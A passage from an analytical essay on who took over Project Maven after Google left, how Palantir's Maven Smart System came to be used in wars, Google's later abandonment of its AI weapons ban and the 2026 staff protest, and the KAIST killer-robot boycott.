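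Google made the handover easy. Walker told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that Google had worked closely with the Pentagon on the transition. Apple, which had shown less interest than its rivals in selling to the military, seems to have been more abrupt. It ended Xnor.ai's Maven work within weeks of buying the company, whereas Google had served out its full contract term.

### Who did the work?

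Poulson (2021) gives the fullest public list of Maven's later suppliers in *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)*, a report for the research group Tech Inquiry. Poulson searched US spending data for payments to subcontractors and found four prime contracts that referred to Maven. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton held one, and ECS Federal, which had been Google's prime contractor, held the other three. ECS Federal's first, code-named Kubera, began on 28 September 2018, while Google was still working on Maven. The other two, Pavement and Avalanche, began in February and April 2020, so the Pentagon kept its prime contractor after Google left.

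The table covers ECS Federal's three contracts. The first four companies received the largest payments, and the other four are included to show the range of the work.

| Subcontractor | Amount | Dates of payments | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $31.6 million | July 2019 to October 2020 | Models for drone video, including infrared and wide-area footage |
| Clarifai | $25.2 million | August 2019 to March 2021 | Drone video, satellite images, facial recognition |
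| Palantir | $24.2 million | December 2018 | Software licences |
| Amazon Web Services | $19.2 million | February to October 2020 | Object detection in drone video, forecasting for the COVID-19 response |
| General Atomics | $12.4 million | May 2020 | AI that runs on the sensor itself |
| Scale AI | $5.6 million | March 2020 | Tools for labelling drone video |
| CrowdAI | $3.7 million | December 2018 to December 2019 | Satellite images, detection of infrastructure and wildfires |
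| Rebellion Defense | $1.3 million | January to March 2021 | Labelling of radar images |

The full list has 33 subcontractors and adds up to about $198 million, half of which went to the top four. By 2021 Maven covered much more than drone video. Some companies translated foreign-language text or sorted captured documents, and others gathered social media posts.

Amazon and Microsoft were already working on Project Maven when Google's employees petitioned, so Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon and Microsoft picked up $50m in US military drone surveillance contracts* is only partly right that they took over Maven work after Google dropped out. Microsoft's listed payments start in July 2019, after it had joined the project. Some of the $50 million would probably have gone to the two companies even if Google had stayed.

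Anduril, which makes surveillance towers and drones, often comes up in discussions of who replaced Google, but it isn't on Poulson's Maven list. Poulson did find a $1.8 million payment to Anduril for deploying and evaluating AI hardware, but it was under a separate contract for a Marine Corps laboratory.

Anduril's absence proves little, however, because Google and Xnor.ai aren't on the list either, and both certainly worked on Maven. Poulson told Marketplace's *Contracts between Big Tech and the military can fly under the radar* (2020) that federal procurement records for the project contain "no mention of Google", and called this kind of subcontracting "purposefully obscured". The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) names three more agreements missing from the list: another ECS Federal contract called Bronze, a contract with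 MORSE Corporation and an agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. About three years after publishing the list, Poulson found that the public record of Pavement, a $142 million contract, had vanished. His *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that a defence official justified the deletion by citing rules that allow the government to withhold contract data, including on national security grounds. The sums in the table are therefore minimum figures.

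### Did Google's exit help Palantir?

Google had been training algorithms for Maven to pick out objects in drone video, and had started building the map on which an operator would see the results. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Katrina Manson calls the map "a kind of Google Earth for war." Her book on the project draws on more than 200 interviews, according to its publisher, W. W. Norton. After Google left, Microsoft, Clarifai and Amazon took over the work on algorithms, and Palantir took over the map.

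Manson explained how Palantir joined Maven in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Palantir had no part in the project at first. Drew Cukor, who ran it, wanted Google, and tried its research laboratories DeepMind and Google Brain before settling for the cloud division. When Google decided not to renew, Cukor phoned Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and flew out to ask the company to build the interface. Palantir hesitated because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. Cukor persuaded the company, and over about six months it developed a pilot in competition with several others, some of which dropped out. The pilot became the Maven Smart System.

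Kraus dates the start of Palantir's work on the platform to 2018, when Google still had a contract. Google announced its exit on 1 June 2018 but stayed until the following March, so Cukor could have made the call that summer and had Palantir at work during Google's last months. The payment for Palantir's licences in December 2018 fits that sequence, though Kraus's date could also mean that Palantir was building a rival product before the announcement.

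Palantir needed the work. One person on the project told Manson that Maven's support "brought Palantir back to life". Manson heard that the company earned little from Maven at first. That is hard to reconcile with $24.2 million in licences, more than the $15 million Google had expected from its 18 months on Maven. The licences may have covered other uses, though.

Palantir might have ended up with the job even if Google had stayed. Cukor had known the company since about 2009 and helped bring its software to Afghanistan in 2011, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks. During the contest for the interface, he spent hours at Palantir on Friday nights, and Manson thinks he always expected it to win. Critics accused him of favouritism, which he denies, and Manson understands that nobody upheld the accusation. If Google's map had disappointed him, Palantir was an obvious alternative. Still,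 he asked Google first and called Palantir only when Google was leaving. Google's exit probably gave Palantir an opening it would otherwise have got later or not at all.

The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (December 2019) repeated a Business Insider report that Palantir was working on the project under the internal name "Tron". The headline is exaggerated, since most of the money on Poulson's list went to other companies. Palantir became dominant later, as the interface became the product that soldiers used.

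### The Maven Smart System goes to war

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether the Maven Smart System could help directly with targeting. The project also started training models on satellite photographs, because an enemy is less likely to shoot down or jam a satellite than a drone.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the first big test, and the software did badly at first because its algorithms had not learned to handle snow or tanks. Manson told Bateman that the targeting team gathered new images, phoned Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms, and retrained the models overnight, partly on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. By May the corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. It sent 70 on some days, and the record for one day was 267. The targets became more useful once the United States had given Ukraine HIMARS,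 a rocket launcher that fires GPS-guided missiles.

Microsoft and Amazon were now doing for Maven in wartime what Google's engineers had done in 2018.

Spending then grew quickly. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year, fixed-price contract worth $480 million for the Maven Smart System prototype, according to GovCon Wire. That averages $96 million a year, nearly ten times the annual value of Google's contract, though for a different and much larger product. NATO bought its own version in spring 2025.

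By 2026 every US combatant command had the system, which drew on about 179 data feeds. It supported the US war against Iran and reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Kraus writes. US Central Command announced that it had hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and about 7,800 by late March, and Manson put the total at 12,000 in April. Central Command has acknowledged using AI tools without naming them, but Manson reported that they included the Maven Smart System and Anthropic's Claude. She warned Hendrix that the speed of the strikes need not be due to AI, since an air force with enough bombs and a target list drawn up before the war could also hit 1,000 targets in a day.

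The Maven Smart System remains a targeting support system because a commander still decides whether to strike, but people do less than they used to. Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 describes a decision process in which humans used to act at six points. Computers replaced them at three of those points, and at another the human became a supervisor. In the early days, officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson concludes from her interviews that targeting was the aim all along. If she is right, the Google employees judged the programme more accurately than their managers did.

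### How much did Maven lose?

Other suppliers received far more money than Google would have earned at its existing rate. If Google had continued at $10 million a year from April 2019 to the end of 2020, it would have earned $17.5 million. Over the same 21 months, Microsoft and Amazon received at least $50.8 million, or 290% of that. The percentage overstates how much of this money replaced Google's, because both companies were already on the project, Amazon's share included the COVID-19 forecasting, and Google's contract was very small to begin with. Google's sales team expected the programme to grow enormously, and Google would presumably have won part of that growth. The programme grew without Google, so the Pentagon evidently found other companies to pay for the work.

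A better measure is the time lost. Work on the algorithms had little or no gap in March 2019, because Xnor.ai maintained the existing models and Google helped with the handover. There may have been a gap in January 2020, when Apple stopped Xnor.ai's work. By then Microsoft and Clarifai were already receiving money to build new models for drone video, and Amazon's first listed payment came in February. Amazon may not have been replacing Xnor.ai, since the Pavement contract also began that month. Either way, the gap in work on the Pentagon's drone video, if any, probably lasted no more than a few weeks.

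The delay to the interface is harder to estimate. Google joined Maven in September 2017 and announced its departure nine months later. If Palantir started from nothing that summer and worked as fast as Google would have, the project lost about nine months, plus the time it took to choose a new supplier. The loss could be smaller, since Google had spent only part of those nine months on the map. The project may even have gained time if Palantir was better at the job, as Cukor came to believe.

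Google's exit could have hurt Maven most in the quality of its algorithms. Cukor regarded Google as the "global A team", in Manson's words, and she describes Maven's software as "extremely shonky for years" after its first successes. Google might have fixed it sooner, but many of the early faults had little to do with who trained the models. In Somalia the software judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off and distracted the analysts. It also labelled far too many things. Engineers had to fit it into old military systems without cloud computing and get it through a long series of security checks, and someone who understood drone analysts' work had to sit with the operators before they would try it again. Google's engineers could have helped with the flickering, but they would still have faced the old systems and reluctant users.

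Google's algorithms were part of this poor early record, and the protests didn't deprive Maven of a finished product. In 2018, while Google was still under contract, Maven reached more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan, but many of its intended users didn't want it.

### Did the delay cost ten lives in Kabul?

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone struck a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed three men and seven children. One of the men, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Pentagon later called the strike a "tragic mistake", according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

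The strike team had no help from Maven. One member of the Maven team blamed this on the resistance at Google, in a LinkedIn post that Kraus quotes. The ten civilians "would have been alive", the post argued, if nobody had delayed the effort to put AI on drone video. It is the most serious charge that anyone has made against the protest, and for it to hold, four things would have to be true:

- Google's exit delayed Maven's drone software by enough to matter in August 2021.
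- Without the delay, the software would have been running on the video that the strike team was watching.
- The software would have spotted something that the team missed, early enough to stop the strike.
- The team would have believed it and held fire.

The delay seems too short to support the claim. The strike happened 29 months after Google's contract ended, and other companies had been building models for drone video for most of that time. Clarifai's work included putting them onto classified networks. A nine-month loss in 2018 should have been made up long before the strike. The argument would be stronger if the protest did wider damage, for instance by making other companies or talented engineers reluctant to help. C4ISRNET describes Google's exit as a larger problem for the Pentagon in attracting technology companies, but this doesn't establish how much later the software arrived.

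The second condition is also doubtful. Maven had reached Afghanistan by 2018, so something else may have kept it off that feed three years later. Users' reluctance and incompatible systems had kept it off other screens, and the withdrawal was a bad time to install new software.

The third condition is the most plausible. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reported that the Air Force inspector general found a series of errors, including a failure to notice a child right before the strike. Maven was meant to find people in drone video. During a raid in Somalia, one of its algorithms detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But Maven's early detections were often wrong, and an operator who has seen dozens of false alarms may ignore a real one. The child also appeared very late, so the software would have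 had little time to help.

Even a correct detection might not have been enough. CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war, summarised the inspector general's causes as confirmation bias, communication breakdowns and execution errors. The Intercept (2021) quoted the view that such incidents are "almost always an intelligence assessment problem". Software that draws a box around a car and labels it "vehicle" doesn't correct a mistaken belief about the driver, but a box labelled "person" next to the car might have made someone hesitate.

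If each of the four conditions independently had a 50% chance of being true, the claim would have about a 6% chance. Those odds are invented, and someone who trusts the software more could reasonably double or triple the result. But all four conditions have to hold, and the delay, the only one that concerns Google, is among the weakest. The claim is possible but unlikely, and the person who made it had worked on the product that supposedly would have saved the victims.

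It also counts only the strikes that better software would have prevented. Faster targeting can lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians live. On the first day of the Iran war in 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school and killed more than 165 people, most of them pupils. A preliminary military investigation blamed outdated intelligence, according to the introduction to an NPR interview with Manson that Stealth Edit Watch archived. In March, the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played any part. If it did, this strike would have to be weighed against the Kabul argument. If it didn't, the strike still shows that a military with Maven in every command can kill civilians because its information is old.

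### Did the exit help defence start-ups?

There are some signs that investors saw a gap in the market when Google left and funded start-ups to fill it. In November 2018, five months after Google's announcement, the Pentagon held an industry day for AI companies. Axios' *Big tech and startups are hungry for defense contracts* (2018) reported that attendance was triple that of the first one a year before. The companies were also more varied. Start-ups then won a good deal of Maven work. Clarifai was the second-largest subcontractor on Poulson's list, and Scale AI, CrowdAI, Primer and Rebellion Defense all received smaller amounts. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, backed Rebellion Defense.

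None of this shows that Google's exit was the reason. The Pentagon had used start-ups as well as large companies from the beginning, including for the original demonstration. The crowd at the industry day may have come for the money. The day before Axios published its story, the Army had announced a $480 million contract with Microsoft for augmented-reality equipment, and a contract of that size would attract companies whatever Google did.

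Google's departure also didn't leave much of a gap to fill. *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020) bases the conclusion in its title on four and a half years of public contract data. Microsoft and Amazon stayed on Maven and took the largest and fourth-largest shares of the later work. A start-up could hardly have told investors in 2019 that the big technology companies had abandoned the field.

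The amounts are also small. The $1.3 million that Rebellion Defense received wouldn't pay many engineers for long, although a Pentagon contract of any size can reassure investors that the military wants a product. Better evidence that Google's exit influenced investors would be statements in which they cited it as a reason for their decisions, or a jump in funding in late 2018 for defence AI companies but not for other AI companies. Later growth in funding is weaker evidence, because the war in Ukraine and the spread of large language models gave investors much stronger reasons to back military technology.

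Xnor.ai is a counterexample. It took over work that Google had refused, but within a year its owners sold it to a company that also refused the work.

The evidence that Palantir benefited is stronger than for any of the start-ups, because Manson can trace its role to a particular phone call. The Pentagon may come to regret Palantir's success. Jon Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon when Maven began, told Manson he worried about a supplier becoming too essential and then raising its prices or ceasing to innovate. Before Google left, Cukor had at least two companies that he thought could build the map. Some officials now doubt whether the Pentagon could replace Palantir.

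## How long did Google's limits on military work last?

Google was already looking for other Pentagon work while other companies took over its share of Maven. Its ban on AI for weapons lasted six years and eight months, from 7 June 2018 to 4 February 2025. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, and this time a staff protest did not stop the company.

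### What the 2018 principles ruled out

Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and anything else whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms
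- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Only the first item let Google weigh benefits against risks. The other three were flat bans, although it isn't clear which surveillance norms count as "internationally accepted".

The principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. Greene also listed productivity tools and other cloud services, and admitted that Google could not control every later use of its technology. This left a lot of room for military use, because a military that rents servers can run many things on them without telling the owner.

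Google judged its own compliance with its AI Principles. In December 2018 it described three groups of reviewers: a "responsible innovation" team that made the first assessments, senior experts from across the company who gave advice, and a council of senior executives that settled the hardest cases. They had completed more than 100 reviews by then, and Google had held back a general-purpose facial recognition tool. Google's *AI Principles review process* compares the method to case law, since reviewers follow earlier decisions. Google also planned to consult outside advisers, but executives who had to think about revenue made the final decisions on difficult contracts.

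### Leaving JEDI and coming back

The first big test was JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. Google withdrew on 8 October 2018, days before bids were due. The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race* reported that Google withdrew because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and because it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

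Google's missing certifications would probably have forced it to withdraw even without its principles, because the Pentagon wanted a single company to do the whole job. The principles may still have made the decision easier. Google also said it would have competed for portions of JEDI if several suppliers could have shared the contract, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. This suggests that its main objection wasn't ethical, though Google may have hoped to pick the harmless portions. *Google Withdraws Plans to Bid for DoD's JEDI Cloud Contract* (Edwards, 2018) reported that Aileen Black said the same week that Google was "heavily pursuing" contracts open to several cloud providers.

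The Pentagon lost nothing by it. Microsoft won JEDI, Amazon challenged the award, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

Eight months after the Maven contract ended, Google said publicly that it wanted more Pentagon work. Kent Walker said in November 2019 that the company already had contracts for cybersecurity, business automation and detecting deepfakes. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) reported that he ruled out working directly on weapons programmes, but found it "frustrating" that people thought Google opposed national security work. A Pentagon cloud contract followed in May 2020. It was worth only "seven figures", according to Washington Technology's *Is Google laying a marker with new DOD cloud pact?* (2020), but Google hoped it would lead to bigger ones.

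In November 2021 Thomas Kurian, then head of Google Cloud, said the company would "proudly work with the DoD" if it won a place on JEDI's replacement. He added that Google would follow its AI principles process, according to GovConWire's *Thomas Kurian*. Google won a place in December 2022, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as AP's *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms* (2022) reported. The contract had a $9 billion ceiling, and the Pentagon committed no money when it made the award, according to AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*. But the contract covered every level of classification and extended to the "tactical edge", meaning forces in the field.

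None of this clearly broke the 2018 principles, which had always allowed cloud work. Google also signed Project Nimbus, a 2021 cloud contract with Israel that critics object to, while its ban on AI for weapons was in force. So we can't judge how strictly Google kept to the ban from how long it lasted.

### Dropping the ban

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the 2018 list with broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. They also wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that democracies should lead and work with companies on national security.

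Only the last of these is a reason to build weapons. The spread of AI makes it harder to police what customers do, but the 2018 principles already distinguished general-purpose tools from custom work. Hassabis and Manyika didn't claim that any of the new frameworks prohibited weapons, so those frameworks were a poor substitute for the ban. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came only weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a link, but no public evidence connects the two events.

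Google now extended its old test for harmful technologies in general to weapons and surveillance. It would assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, and would stay "consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. An employee who objected to a weapons contract could no longer point to a rule against it and would have to argue that Google had misjudged the benefits and risks.

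Hassabis denied that anything important had changed. "We're the same people who we were yesterday," he said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to a piece for Transformer by Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind in 2026. Hassabis may have meant that he would still turn down the same projects, but the published principles had changed.

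The table shows how long each commitment lasted. The first row relies on Turner's description of the promise Google made when it bought DeepMind.

| Commitment | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military use of DeepMind's AI | 2014 | December 2025 at the latest, when Gemini went to Pentagon staff | About 11 or 12 years |
| No AI for weapons | 7 June 2018 | 4 February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
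| No AI for surveillance that violates international norms | 7 June 2018 | 4 February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| Respect for international law and human rights | 7 June 2018 | Still in the principles, in looser wording | 8 years 6 months so far |

Google's promise not to seek more Maven contracts may have outlasted the weapons ban. But the promise has little effect now, because the Pentagon can use Gemini for similar work without a contract that mentions Maven.

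### From office software to classified networks

Google built up its military business quickly after the ban ended. In May 2025 it announced that the Pentagon had authorised its cloud equipment for secret data and that customers could use Gemini on Top Secret systems, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). On 9 December it announced that Gemini would power GenAI.mil, a service for all three million Pentagon personnel. The Alphabet Workers Union objected in its *AWU Statement on Google's Partnership with the U.S. Department of War* (2025). In March 2026 Google added AI agents to the Pentagon's unclassified systems, The Next Web reported.

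Google made the classified agreement on 27 April 2026. It allows Google's AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". It also says that the AI should not be used for certain purposes, but lawyers doubt that Google could enforce this. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the agreement amended an existing contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

Google had still turned down at least one military project that winter. It entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and its proposal was among those that succeeded. On 11 February it told the government it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported an internal ethics review, citing records Bloomberg had seen rather than Google's official explanation. If the review was the reason for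 the withdrawal, Google still had some limit on weapons a year after deleting the written one. But somebody at Google had thought it acceptable to enter the contest, which would have been much harder to justify under the 2018 wording.

A review like this works best when Google knows what the customer wants to build. Google could tell what a drone-swarm contest was for, but it may never learn what an officer on a classified network asks Gemini to do.

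### The second protest

More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter to Pichai asking Google to refuse classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their main argument was that Google can't see how anyone uses its AI on a classified network with no outside connection, so it has to trust the Pentagon, as The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explained. The signatories also wanted an ethics board to evaluate future military deals, Quartz (2026) reported.

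The letter came too late to stop the agreement. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared at about midday in Washington on 27 April, and Google signed at 4 p.m. the same day. The letter later reached around 1,000 signatures, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed work | An 18-month contract already under way | A new agreement |
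| Signatures | About 3,100, rising to as many as 4,600 | About 600, rising to about 1,000 |
| Time from public letter to Google's decision | Two months | Hours |
| Google's policy on weapons | Not yet written | Ban already removed |
| Management's response | Regret, and no renewal | Pride in military work |
| Resignations | About a dozen by June | At least four by late October |

Walker replied to the staff on 28 April. In a memo that did not confirm the contract existed, he wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Greene, by contrast, had been apologetic about Maven in 2018.

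### An attempt to stop the deal from inside

Turner had been trying to prevent the agreement for two months. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes how he deliberately avoided the methods of 2018. Consistent with Belfield's argument about bargaining power, he thought Google would tolerate 100 engineers resigning but not the loss of a few researchers it couldn't replace. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project.

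On 26 February Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging colleagues to "stand strong with Anthropic", which was resisting the Pentagon's terms. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. Turner contacted them privately, and within a day or two about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to act.

In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner had asked Dean to sign and had recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from DeepMind. The New York Times then reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered that the company had dropped a contract in 2018, and the brief made them worry that it might back out again. The Maven protest was therefore still hurting Google's reputation as a supplier eight years later. The damage was not severe, since Google signed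 with the Pentagon less than six weeks after the report.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body under the chief scientist. To make it easier to accept, he gave Google's cloud division two of the body's seven seats and let the body delay a deal by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but their AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Two weeks later Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. They passed him on to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months, and Google signed before he got one.

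Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean never made the threat. This is the weakest part of the account, since Dean might have threatened to resign and still failed to stop the deal. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the proposed terms, so Google's choice was probably to sign or walk away. Dean left in August, and Turner acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. In an interview cited in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean said leaving a public company gave him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries.

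Turner is more convincing on how managers handled the opposition. They repeatedly assured him that Google would never accept an "all lawful use" deal. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that "one DeepMind researcher", who may have been Turner, was given the same assurances. Either the managers did not know what Google was negotiating, or they misled their staff.

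Hassabis never sided with the protesters. At a staff meeting in January, he had said he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach and that "It's incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments", according to Claw Times. His examples were cybersecurity and biosecurity, TechSpot reported, which the 2018 principles would have allowed. The April agreement went well beyond those examples. Hassabis stepped aside as head of DeepMind in August, and Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, points to problems other than military work.

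### Resignations and Google's reply

Turner resigned after the agreement. In June René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, also quit over it, complaining that "Management has lost its moral compass". Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in early October, and Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, left on 20 October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. At least these four people left, and the BBC spoke to others who had left or were leaving but gave no total.

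Some of them also had reasons for leaving besides the Pentagon. Liguori also objected to Project Nimbus, and Kirsch doubted that Google's oversight was good enough to develop superintelligence safely.

Google told the BBC that it follows "a consistent process" for public contracts, including compliance with its acceptable use policies and AI principles, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). The drone contest suggests that this process can still stop a project. But the current principles are much easier to comply with than the 2018 ones, so Google's statement doesn't address the complaint that it had relaxed them.

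Employees did win a concession. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce its lifetime non-disparagement agreement against people who criticised it after leaving. Liguori had spoken to reporters despite being bound by this agreement, and Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, gives Liguori part of the credit. The concession did not change the contract, though it may make later protests easier.

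### Why did the same tactic fail?

Google could satisfy its employees in 2018 by letting a small contract run out, but in 2026 it would have had to refuse new work for a customer whose business it had sought for years, and it no longer had a written ban to justify refusing. The dates support this explanation better than any other. Google dropped the ban 15 months before the agreement and put Gemini on Pentagon computers four months before it, and DeepMind's chief had publicly backed the company before the letter was written.

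Google's rivals OpenAI and xAI had also already accepted similar terms. Google pointed to them when it said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of suppliers, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). But Microsoft and Amazon were working on Maven in 2018 and Google left anyway, so the presence of competitors can't be the whole explanation.

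Refusing the Pentagon's terms had become riskier for AI companies. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. There is no public evidence that this pressure changed Google's decision. Google signed 72 days before the deadline, so it could have waited longer if it had been reluctant. Turner's informed opinion is that fear of the Trump administration partly explains the silence among senior people.

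The evidence for secrecy is mixed. Google never told employees that it had signed, and they learned of it from news stories colleagues shared. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said some staff hadn't heard of the protest letter. But Google had kept Maven quiet too, and the press had reported on the Gemini negotiations by late February. Employees who followed the news had two months' warning, though they didn't know the date or the terms.

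Laura Nolan blames Google's closure of internal forums after Maven, though she had resigned and may not have seen this herself. Liguori gives some first-hand support. She says that when she posted links internally to articles about Project Nimbus, Google deleted them if they contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language. But Turner found 250 signatories in a day or two, partly through an internal channel, so organising was still possible, at least within DeepMind.

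The argument about layoffs rests almost entirely on opinion. Laura Nolan and the anonymous researcher both think job cuts have weakened employees, but neither offers evidence that people stayed silent for this reason. An engineer who fears being laid off is plausibly less likely to sign a letter. But layoffs explain the silence of ordinary programmers better than that of leading AI researchers, whose skills other companies still wanted. Turner, for instance, turned down an approach from OpenAI.

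Some potential protesters may have left Google. A DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who felt strongly about the company's change of position had already left, and another thought that early-career researchers could fill the empty posts. If they are right, each round of resignations leaves fewer employees who would join the next protest.

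## Did protests at other companies and universities stop military work?

Protests elsewhere had mixed results, as they did at Google, and most of the military work continued even where protesters won something. One day after a boycott began, a South Korean university promised not to build autonomous weapons. Microsoft refused to stop work on an Army headset in 2019, but cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. Google and Amazon kept a cloud contract with Israel despite years of protest.

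### KAIST and Hanwha Systems

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a state-run university, opened a research centre with the defence company Hanwha Systems. *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part. The centre was to work on a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object tracking.

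Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul. Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott, according to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*.

In their letter, which Conn (2018) reprinted in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, the boycotters demanded only an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Until they received it, they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects. They did not ask KAIST to close the centre or break with Hanwha.

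The 56 signatories came from 30 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. None of them worked in South Korea, so they risked much less than a Google employee who signed a petition against Maven. KAIST risked more than they did, because a university with international ambitions needs foreign visitors and co-authors. The letter also appeared days before UN talks on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva, when the publicity would hurt KAIST most.

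Shin immediately replied that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". The researchers ended the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it. Walsh called it "an overnight success" in TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends*, and said that more than a month of private requests had achieved nothing, which is good evidence that the public threat produced the promise.

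It is less clear that the promise changed any research. Jun's article described AI arms in general as weapons that find and destroy targets without human control, such as missiles, submarines and quadcopters. The press release that ended the boycott applied this description to the KAIST centre. But none of the centre's four tasks was to build a weapon that picks its own targets, although one of them, object tracking, could be used in such a weapon.

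The researchers still had reasons to be suspicious. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, traced the talk of competing to develop "autonomous arms" to the partners' own press release. KAIST later removed its news of the opening ceremony from its website. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), Shin listed the centre's aims as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, but left out the command system and object tracking, the two tasks closest to combat.

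The work stayed at KAIST. The day after the boycott letter appeared, the university said it would keep cooperating with Hanwha and would not stop its defence research, Park reported. Two years later, *Geophysical Navigation for UUV without External Telemetry Systems* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2020) described a method for navigating an unmanned submarine using the seabed's shape and the Earth's magnetic field and gravity. In simulations, it cut the average position error near the surface from 88 metres to 17 metres. Hanwha Systems paid for the research, and one of its engineers was a co-author. The paper doesn't name the disputed centre, but the subject matches one of the four tasks. The research also fits within Shin's promise, because the method estimates the submarine's position and doesn't choose targets.

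KAIST's military research expanded after the boycott. KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*, which runs to 2021, lists an agreement with the South Korean navy in May 2018, only weeks later, and an Army AI centre in March 2019, but no closure of the Hanwha centre. In 2019 KAIST also won a seven-year defence AI centre and a six-year project on unmanned swarms.

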